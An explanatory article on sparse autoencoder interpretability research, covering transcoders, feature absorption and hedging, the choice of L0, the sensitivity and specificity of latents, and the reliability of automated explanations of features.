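Replacing the encoder also changes which inputs count as activating a feature. In the experiments that optimised the feature strengths for each input, the strengths changed while the decoder directions stayed the same. Two methods can therefore use the same direction for a feature but detect it in different texts.

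### Transcoders

In an SAE the encoder and decoder weights at least belong to the same space, because the SAE rebuilds its own input. A transcoder is a similar network that researchers train to imitate a part of the model, usually an MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

ŷ = W_d f(x) + b_d, with f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e).

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where y is the MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. The encoder weights detect something in the MLP's input, and the decoder weights represent what the MLP adds in response. Like a neuron, a transcoder latent can therefore detect one thing and write another. For instance, it might detect the name of a landmark and write a direction that raises the logit for the city where the landmark stands.

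A transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors usually have the same number of entries, because MLPs read from and write to the residual stream, so we can compute the cosine between them. A low cosine doesn't have to come from interference, since the landmark that the encoder detects and the city that the decoder writes would have different directions even if all features were at right angles. The decoder weights also don't show how the model represents the feature that the encoder detects. That requires a third vector, Σx w, where Σx is the covariance of the MLP's inputs and w is the encoder weights. It gives the direction in which the inputs move as the encoder's reading rises, and it isn't among the transcoder's weights.

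## Why can a feature stay silent when its direction is present?

A latent can stay off even though its feature is present, because a more specific latent activates instead and adds some of the feature's direction to the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and gives an example from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 activates on tokens that start with the letter S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which otherwise activates only on variants of that word, such as "SHORT", activates instead. Its decoder weights include some of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction still contains that direction while latent 6510 is at zero.

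### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption, unlike the interference in the previous section, doesn't require overlapping directions. Suppose a general feature ("starts with S") has direction P and a specific feature ("short") has direction C. P and C are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The specific feature occurs only with the general one, so an activation that contains either feature is P or P + C.

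An SAE could give each feature its own latent, with encoder and decoder weights both equal to the feature's direction. It would then reconstruct both activations exactly. On P + C both latents have the value 1, so the L1 penalty, leaving out the constant λ, is 2. The following weights also reconstruct both activations exactly:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Value on P | Value on P + C |
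|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | P − C | P | 1 | 0 |
| Specific | √2 C | (P + C)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

On P + C, the specific latent adds 1.41 × (P + C)/√2 = P + C, which leaves nothing for the general latent to add. The penalty on P + C falls from 2 to 1.41, and the penalty on P stays at 1. Training therefore favours the second set of weights, in which the general latent doesn't fire on P + C. The cosine between encoder and decoder weights is now 0.71 for each latent, even though the two features don't interfere with each other.

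Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result for decoder weights of any length, in which the penalty on P + C falls from 2 to 1. Their proof also covers intermediate amounts of absorption, δ, between 0 and 1. The general latent has encoder weights P − δC, the specific latent has decoder weights C + δP, and the average penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability of P + C and p₁₀ the probability of P alone. Every increase in δ lowers the penalty, so gradient descent can move from no absorption to full absorption without ever making the loss worse. The same is true with unit-length decoder weights, for which the penalty on P + C is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

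This saving depends on a strict hierarchy, in which C never occurs without P. If it sometimes did, the specific latent would reconstruct C as P + C, with a squared error of 1. Strict hierarchies are common. For example, "short" always starts with S, and a dog is always an animal. A general latent can also have many exceptions. If n specific features, no two of which occur together, are absorbed in this way, the general latent's encoder weights become P − C₁ − … − Cₙ, and their cosine with its decoder weights is 1/√(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three exceptions.

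### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues checked that training produces such weights. They made artificial activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the encoder weights for feature 0 acquired a negative component of feature 1, and the decoder weights for feature 1 became a mixture of both features' directions. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected.

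With full absorption, one latent adds P and C in a fixed ratio. If the strengths of the features vary, the reconstruction is no longer exact, and the general latent has to supply some of the difference. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly around 1. When both features were present at strength 1, the latent for feature 0 had a value of 0.22, compared with 1 when feature 0 was present alone. At a strength of 0.9 the latent's value was 0.12, and at 0.75 it was zero. They call this partial absorption, and it means that a weak activation does not always mean the feature is weakly present.

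Partial absorption also occurred when the hierarchy was imperfect. When feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the activation of feature 0's latent fell to 0.67 when both were present. In a similar toy experiment, a sparsity penalty four times as strong reduced this activation to zero.

Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues tried this with 12 features and an SAE that could activate two latents per input on average, and the same pattern appeared. Under such a limit, representing two features with one latent lets another latent activate, which improves the reconstruction.

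### First letters in language models

Spelling is a convenient test for real models because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in each of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents, the matching latent tended to be right when it was on (high precision) but missed many words that began with its letter (low recall). SAEs with many active latents tended to have low precision and high recall.

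Low recall could have other causes, so Chanin and colleagues used ablation to find where the missing information had gone. The decoder weights of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the direction. Setting it to zero lowered the logit for S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. Every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution, ablating what was left had no significant effect. So the model was using the part of the contribution that lay along the "starts with S" direction.

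Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general latent gives way to several narrower ones that are still easy to interpret. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. To avoid counting such cases, Chanin and colleagues first looked for sets of latents that together detect a letter. They counted an absorption only if

- every latent in the set was off on a token that the probe classified correctly;
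- the latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe; and
- its effect was larger than that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe identified.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer active latents per input. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by about layer 18 attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model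 gives its answer, and ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

The effect of size is a problem because researchers train larger SAEs to find more features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small transformer trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

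### Tied weights and decoder readings

Tying the encoder and decoder weights is an obvious remedy for absorption, which requires them to differ. A tied latent for P could stay off on P + C only if its weights contained a negative component of C, and the latent would then wrongly add that component to the reconstruction whenever P was present alone. In the toy model with four features, an SAE with tied weights recovered every feature. It also recovered ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero because tied weights can't cancel the interference. Tying worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, where some latents still appeared to mix features.

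Another proposal is to look for absorption in an existing SAE by ranking inputs twice, once by their dot product with a latent's encoder weights and once by their dot product with its decoder weights. In the P and C example, "short" gets 0 from the general latent's encoder weights but 1 from its decoder weights, the same as any other word that starts with S. A large difference between an input's two ranks would suggest a possible exception. However, when directions overlap, the decoder ranking includes the false alarms that untied encoder weights are supposed to remove, so an input that ranks highly only by decoder weights could be a missed case or a false alarm. Further evidence is needed to tell which.

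### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss instead. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, the largest of which is the full SAE. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors.

Suppose the smallest group contains only the general latent from the P and C example. On P + C, the group's squared error is 2 if this latent is off and 1 if it is on at strength 1. Leaving the latent off therefore worsens this group's reconstruction, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity. In a toy hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that general latents in a Matryoshka SAE stayed on together with the specific ones, while those in an ordinary SAE switched off. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had significantly lower absorption rates than ordinary ones at the same sparsity, though their reconstruction was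 slightly worse.

### Feature hedging

A single latent can, however, reduce its error of 1 on P + C by changing direction. Suppose P occurs alone in 30% of activations and P + C in 10%. A latent along P has a mean squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards C, to 0.96P + 0.29C, reduces the error to 0.07. The latent that should represent "starts with S" then includes part of the "short" direction.

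Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. It occurs when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately. The reconstruction term causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption, and hedging requires only a correlation, not a strict hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other's direction. Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't prevent hedging, because it changes both in roughly the same way.

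To measure hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder weights had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, further training should remove that part. In one case study, they added a single latent, which came to activate on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which appears in such links. They found hedging in every SAE they tested for Gemma-2-2B, with sizes from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer.

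This makes the size of an SAE hard to choose, because more latents mean more absorption and fewer mean more hedging. The small inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE act like small SAEs, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by weighting the inner groups' losses. Absorption subtracts C from the general latent's encoder weights and hedging adds it, so a suitable loss weight might make the errors cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a loss weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

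Part of that evidence is now weaker. One of the benchmarks was Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether ablating a few latents damages the probe for one concept and spares the others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports that the benchmark's scores can get worse the longer an SAE trains, and advises against using it. The improvement in sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify inputs, does not depend on that benchmark. But Chanin and colleagues also showed that a single weight can't always balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

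### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can also have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at a time. Researchers call the average number of active latents per input L0, and usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. In a toy model with 50 features at right angles, 11 of them present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features, while with an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

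This mixing lowers the loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have favoured the SAE with the wrong features. Negative correlations are a particular concern because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

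They propose estimating the right L0 from the decoder weights. Mixing the same features into many latents makes their decoder weights more alike, and in the toy model the average absolute cosine between pairs was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 this method suggested matched the one with the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. In the first-letter experiments, though, the best L0 differed between letters, which complicates the idea of one correct value. The sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters like Z, while the best L0 for others was around 30 to 50.

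### Results from 2026

Toy models with a handful of features may exaggerate these problems or miss others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and many are correlated. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97. All the features in this test are directions by construction, so an SAE may fail to find a clean latent for a feature in a real model even if that feature is a direction.

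The benchmark also suggests that a stronger encoder, one that reconstructs activations better, does not necessarily detect the features in them better. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the lowest reconstruction error of the types tested but matched the true features poorly. As the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but matched the features worse.

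Other work tries to reduce absorption by changing the loss or the training text. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty treating each input separately, so that nothing in the loss favours using the same latent for "starts with S" on "short" as on other words. It adds a penalty for inconsistent choices across a batch of inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

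In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" differently, to mean a general direction replacing the specific ones. Suppose k specific features are present together, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. If each active latent adds a sparsity penalty of λ to the loss, using k latents adds λk. Using only the shared direction adds λ plus a squared error of α²k, which is lower once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In their main tests on Pythia-160M, the latents they studied at layer 6 had a median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder weights. This high cosine is evidence that these latents have little absorption of the "starts with S" kind. It is weaker evidence against hedging, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it, because hedging leaves the two sets of weights aligned.

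### Two readings of untied weights

Neel Nanda interpreted the low cosines in the previous section as a sign that untied encoder weights reduce interference. But untied weights also let an SAE learn exceptions, where a latent stays inactive even though its direction is present. These exceptions lower the SAE's sparsity penalty but make its latents harder to interpret.

The weights alone aren't enough to determine which of these readings is correct. In the P and C example, the specific latent's decoder direction is Q = (P + C)/√2. The general latent's encoder weights, P − C, have a dot product of 1 with P and 0 with Q. The specific latent's encoder weights, √2 C, have a dot product of 0 with P and 1 with Q. These are the detectors that would cancel interference between two overlapping features with directions P and Q. If the model had those two features and they never occurred together, the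 activations would be the same and the SAE would be correct. The SAE's loss would also be the same in both cases, because the inputs, weights and reconstructions are identical.

Variation in strength can help show whether the latent's silence is an error. If "short" sometimes occurs with a weaker "starts with S" component, the activation is mP + C with m below 1, which no sum of positive amounts of P and Q can produce. The model's use of the direction is more direct evidence. If the model spells "short" using the same direction as it does for other words that start with S, then "starts with S" is present on "short" and the latent's silence is an error. The ablation of latent 1085 supports this reading, because removing the probe's direction also removed the latent's effect on spelling.

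There is good evidence that untied weights produce misleading exceptions for first letters. Absorption is not a safe explanation for every low cosine, though, because the toy SAE with tied weights also performed worse when directions overlapped. It is still unknown how much each cause contributes to the typical difference between encoder and decoder weights.

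## What do the inputs that activate a feature reveal, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it. These texts show what the latent responds to, but not what it misses. Someone who read only the texts that activate latent 6510 would conclude that it detects words starting with S, and would have no reason to suspect that it does not activate on "short". Finding such a gap requires texts chosen because they contain the concept, whether or not they activate the latent.

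### From activating texts to a description

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that carries out the usual procedure for every latent in an SAE. The software runs a corpus through the language model and the SAE and records each latent's value at each token. For each latent, it then selects 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens, and gives the passages and activation values to a second language model, the explainer. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". Finally, a scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages activate the latent.

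The choice of corpus affects which activating inputs are found. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the latents never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. Passage length matters too, because a 32-token passage may be too short to activate a latent that depends on longer context.

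The procedure also works by hand. For the SAE described earlier, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a latent's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of them scored how well the examples in each interval fitted a single interpretation, without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. Examples with strong activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weak activations.

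### Specificity and sensitivity

A description can fail in two ways: the latent may activate when the concept is absent, or stay off when the concept is present. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson define a measure for each in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. If F means that the latent fires and C means that the concept is present,

specificity = P(C | F) and sensitivity = P(F | C).

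These are the precision and recall of the latent as a detector. (In medicine, "specificity" has a different meaning, the probability that a test is negative for someone without the disease.) Bayes' theorem connects the two:

sensitivity = specificity × P(F) / P(C).

Researchers can estimate a feature's specificity by reading the texts that activate it. To estimate its sensitivity, they also need to know how common the concept is in the corpus, which is hard to measure for a concept like "neuroscience".

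Arabic script is an easier case because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Bricken and colleagues could therefore score every token by how much likelier it was in Arabic script than in the whole corpus. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens that activated one latent. This share rose with activation strength, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Most of the latent's total activation therefore came from Arabic text, though many of its weakest activations did not.

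A latent with high specificity can have almost any sensitivity. With a specificity of 81%, a latent that fired on 0.1% of all tokens would detect 62% of the Arabic ones, while a latent that fired on 0.01% would detect 6%. Bricken and colleagues checked sensitivity by looking at Arabic tokens on which the latent was off. In a random sample, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer had split a character into two tokens, the main latent fired only on the second, and a third latent fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the main latent's activation and the Arabic score (with negative scores set to zero) was 0.74.

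A mismatch can also occur because the test is wrong. Bricken and colleagues used a similar score for DNA sequences, which recognised only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the examples they show where the DNA latent and the score disagreed, the latent was right. For instance, the score failed when a sequence had a space in the middle. For base64, a way of writing data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. They attribute this mostly to the score being so broad that it also covered hexadecimal strings, which had their own latent.

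Specificity and sensitivity depend on both the latent and its description. A latent will appear unspecific if its description is too narrow, because many activating texts won't fit it, and insensitive if the description is too broad. A researcher who finds low sensitivity therefore has to decide whether the latent or the description is the cause.

### Concepts that no single latent covers

Turner and colleagues measured the sensitivity of well-known latents from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They took four that the study had presented as examples, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for relevance on a scale from 0 to 10. Snippets about the bridge were too rare to analyse. For the other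 three concepts, Turner and colleagues selected the snippets rated at least 9 and counted a snippet as detected if the latent was active on any of its tokens.

Even by this generous criterion, the latents stayed off in most of the highly relevant snippets. The brain science latent missed a passage on the molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10. The transit latent missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attraction latent missed a description of Angkor Wat. In each case, other latents in the SAE were more sensitive but tended to fit the concept less well. For example, the latent that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people. The best of these more sensitive latents was one for the history of tourist attractions, which fired in every snippet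 rated 9 or above but missed some with somewhat lower ratings.

Turner and colleagues suggest that several latents together represent a broad topic, as the family of latents for Arabic script does. For example, one latent fired near the word "brain" in places where the brain science latent often didn't. Among the 50 latents that responded to the most snippets, different groups were active on different types of snippet. Turner and colleagues conclude that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures a concept.

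This explanation needs testing, because an SAE with millions of latents will have some active on any text. A group of latents that covers a concept is informative only if its members are also specific to that concept. Turner and colleagues found some specificity in the additional latents, but could not account for every clear instance of a concept with interpretable latents. In the worst case, they write, the SAE misses some of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge of these topics.

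For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests groups of latents. It matches them to concepts people have labelled in images, then changes a single attribute in a synthetic image to check whether the matched latents change in the right direction and respond selectively to that attribute. Making an SAE larger sometimes worsened the agreement between latents and concepts.

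A label that is too broad could also explain the results of Turner and colleagues. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ruled this out by measuring sensitivity without a label. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, most of them among the texts that activated it most strongly, and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents whose descriptions had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

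These failures don't seem to come from badly written test texts. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from texts that did activate it, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Absorption is one known cause of such failures. Like absorption, low sensitivity was more common in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. Tian and colleagues excluded many latents from these averages, including 79% of those in the largest SAEs, because they were rare or failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

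The two studies' results are compatible because the latents were tested on different texts. Turner and colleagues used any text relevant to neuroscience, whereas Tian and colleagues used close imitations of the texts that activated each latent. A latent could reliably detect one kind of neuroscience passage and still miss most of the field, in which case only its label, "brain sciences", would be wrong.

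### What the strongest activations hide

The ten or twenty texts that activate a latent most strongly usually have the most obvious theme, but Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have just one when researchers look only at the top examples. Weaker activations are harder to interpret. They may come from other features whose directions overlap with the latent's, or from a slight angle between the latent's direction and the feature's.

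Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of examples changes the description of a latent. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out texts that didn't activate the latent, but they missed many of the texts that activated it weakly. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations covered more of the activating texts but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that uses only strong activations can't detect that a description misses weakly activating texts, because it checks the description only against the kind of text it was written from.

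The top examples can even suggest a different meaning in each corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used the language model BERT to turn each sentence into a vector with 768 entries, and treated each entry as a neuron. The Quora questions with the highest values of neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these sets would have supported a confident interpretation by itself.

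Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four corpora without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random samples. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested directions chosen at random, which had patterns in 82% of sets. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

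One direction can appear to have different meanings in different corpora. Suppose the first entry of a vector measures how much a sentence is about songs, and the second how much it is about dated events. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two. In a corpus with song strengths of up to 5 and no dated events, the highest reading along this direction is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the top sentences are all about songs. In a corpus with event strengths of up to 4 and no songs, the highest reading is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the top sentences are all about events.

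Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction in one corpus have little to do with those in another. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 27 patterns in 30 sets, while another found 30 in 52.

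They also found evidence of directions with a stable meaning by looking at the whole range of activations instead of only the top. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands and counted how often common tokens appeared in each. In 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the token's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell from band to band in all four corpora. Chance would produce this in about 1.7% of pairs for a single corpus, and far more rarely in all four.

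SAE latents are less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, because a latent is zero on most inputs and researchers can sample from all the inputs in their corpus that activate it. They still can't see how the latent behaves on text outside that corpus.

### Automated explanations

Reading examples by hand is too slow for millions of latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the explanation and its evaluation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts along with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other texts. The explanation's score, now called a simulation score, is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

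OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which, according to OpenAI's announcement, means that they account for most of what strongly activates the neuron. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

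In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the explanations with simulation scores of 0.8 or more. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fitted an explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. Sensitivity averaged 0.64 and specificity 0.50. (They call these "precision" and "recall" respectively, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron.) One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better on these tests (the correlation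 was −0.1).

Simulation scores missed these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test texts. Each score used ten texts, five with very strong activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong examples all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if a random text contains "2001". If a fraction p of texts do, the probability of this is

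1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

When one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. If the test misses it, the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler tasks that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the right ones are marked. A description that identifies the right token but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two are most useful together. They cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, so each description can be tested on 100 activating passages from across the whole range of activation strengths and 100 passages that don't activate the latent. Fuzzing agreed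 best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent activates in fewer than 0.01% of passages in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If 100 of a million ordinary passages activate the latent, the scorer finds 90 of them but also wrongly selects about 100,000 others. A description with a detection score of 0.9 could therefore be far too broad to predict when the latent will activate.

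### Looking for counterexamples

Random texts are an easy test of a latent's description because few of them come close to the concept. A better test checks whether the latent activates on texts that fit the description or almost fit it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automated explanations tend to be too broad and overlook multiple meanings. They look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent, because these are more likely to expose a false explanation.

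The interpretability team at Anthropic described a related test in August 2024. Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The team takes latents that are active on just one of them, and Claude has to predict which one from each latent's activating examples. The team designed the test because latents often failed such comparisons. For example, a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

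Abstract labels such as "reasoning" are especially vulnerable to counterexamples. Researchers often find "reasoning" latents by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't, but reasoning also comes with typical words, so a latent that activates only on phrases like "let me check" would pass the comparison. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that the sparsity penalty encourages latents like this, because it can favour stable, simple cues over the varied activity that accompanies reasoning. They test "reasoning" latents by injecting tokens into texts and by having a language model search for counterexamples.

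*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a language-model agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature, tests them with targeted prompts and refines them over several rounds. On Gemma 2 models, this gave better explanations than a single attempt.

A vague description is hard to refute, even by testing it on many texts. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose writing descriptions in a structured language instead of ordinary English. These were about as accurate as English descriptions, but shorter and more consistent. A precisely worded description is easier to test, though it may still be wrong.

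### How much a high score proves

A high score means that a description helped a scorer predict a latent's activations on one set of test texts. Several 2026 studies found that it is often evidence of little else.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They worked with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation. This is close to 1 if differences between latents persist from one run to the next, and close to 0 if they don't. When only the random choice of example texts changed, the figure for simulation was −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus. The average score over all latents was fairly stable, but the latents that ranked highest in one run were mostly not those that ranked highest in the next. A researcher who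 picks the ten best-scoring latents for further study may be picking them largely by luck.

A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the latents are about equally good, but the rankings would be no more useful in that case. Across both models, the choices of corpus, examples, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Comparisons between SAEs in different papers are therefore hard to trust unless the papers used the same procedure.

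The results for fuzzing are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human judgement, but van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change they tried. Even when they reworded an explanation without changing its meaning, fuzzing scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus, while the correlations for simulation and detection were both above 0.8. Fuzzing scores can agree with human judgement on average over 81 descriptions even if the score for an individual latent isn't repeatable.

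In fuzzing tests, the number of marked tokens can also reveal which passages are activating. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. In activating passages, the software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In non-activating passages, it marked as many tokens as were active at all in an average activating passage. The non-activating passages therefore had more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. On 500 new latents, a version of the rule that wasn't given that number still outperformed the models, by 0.902 to 0.844.

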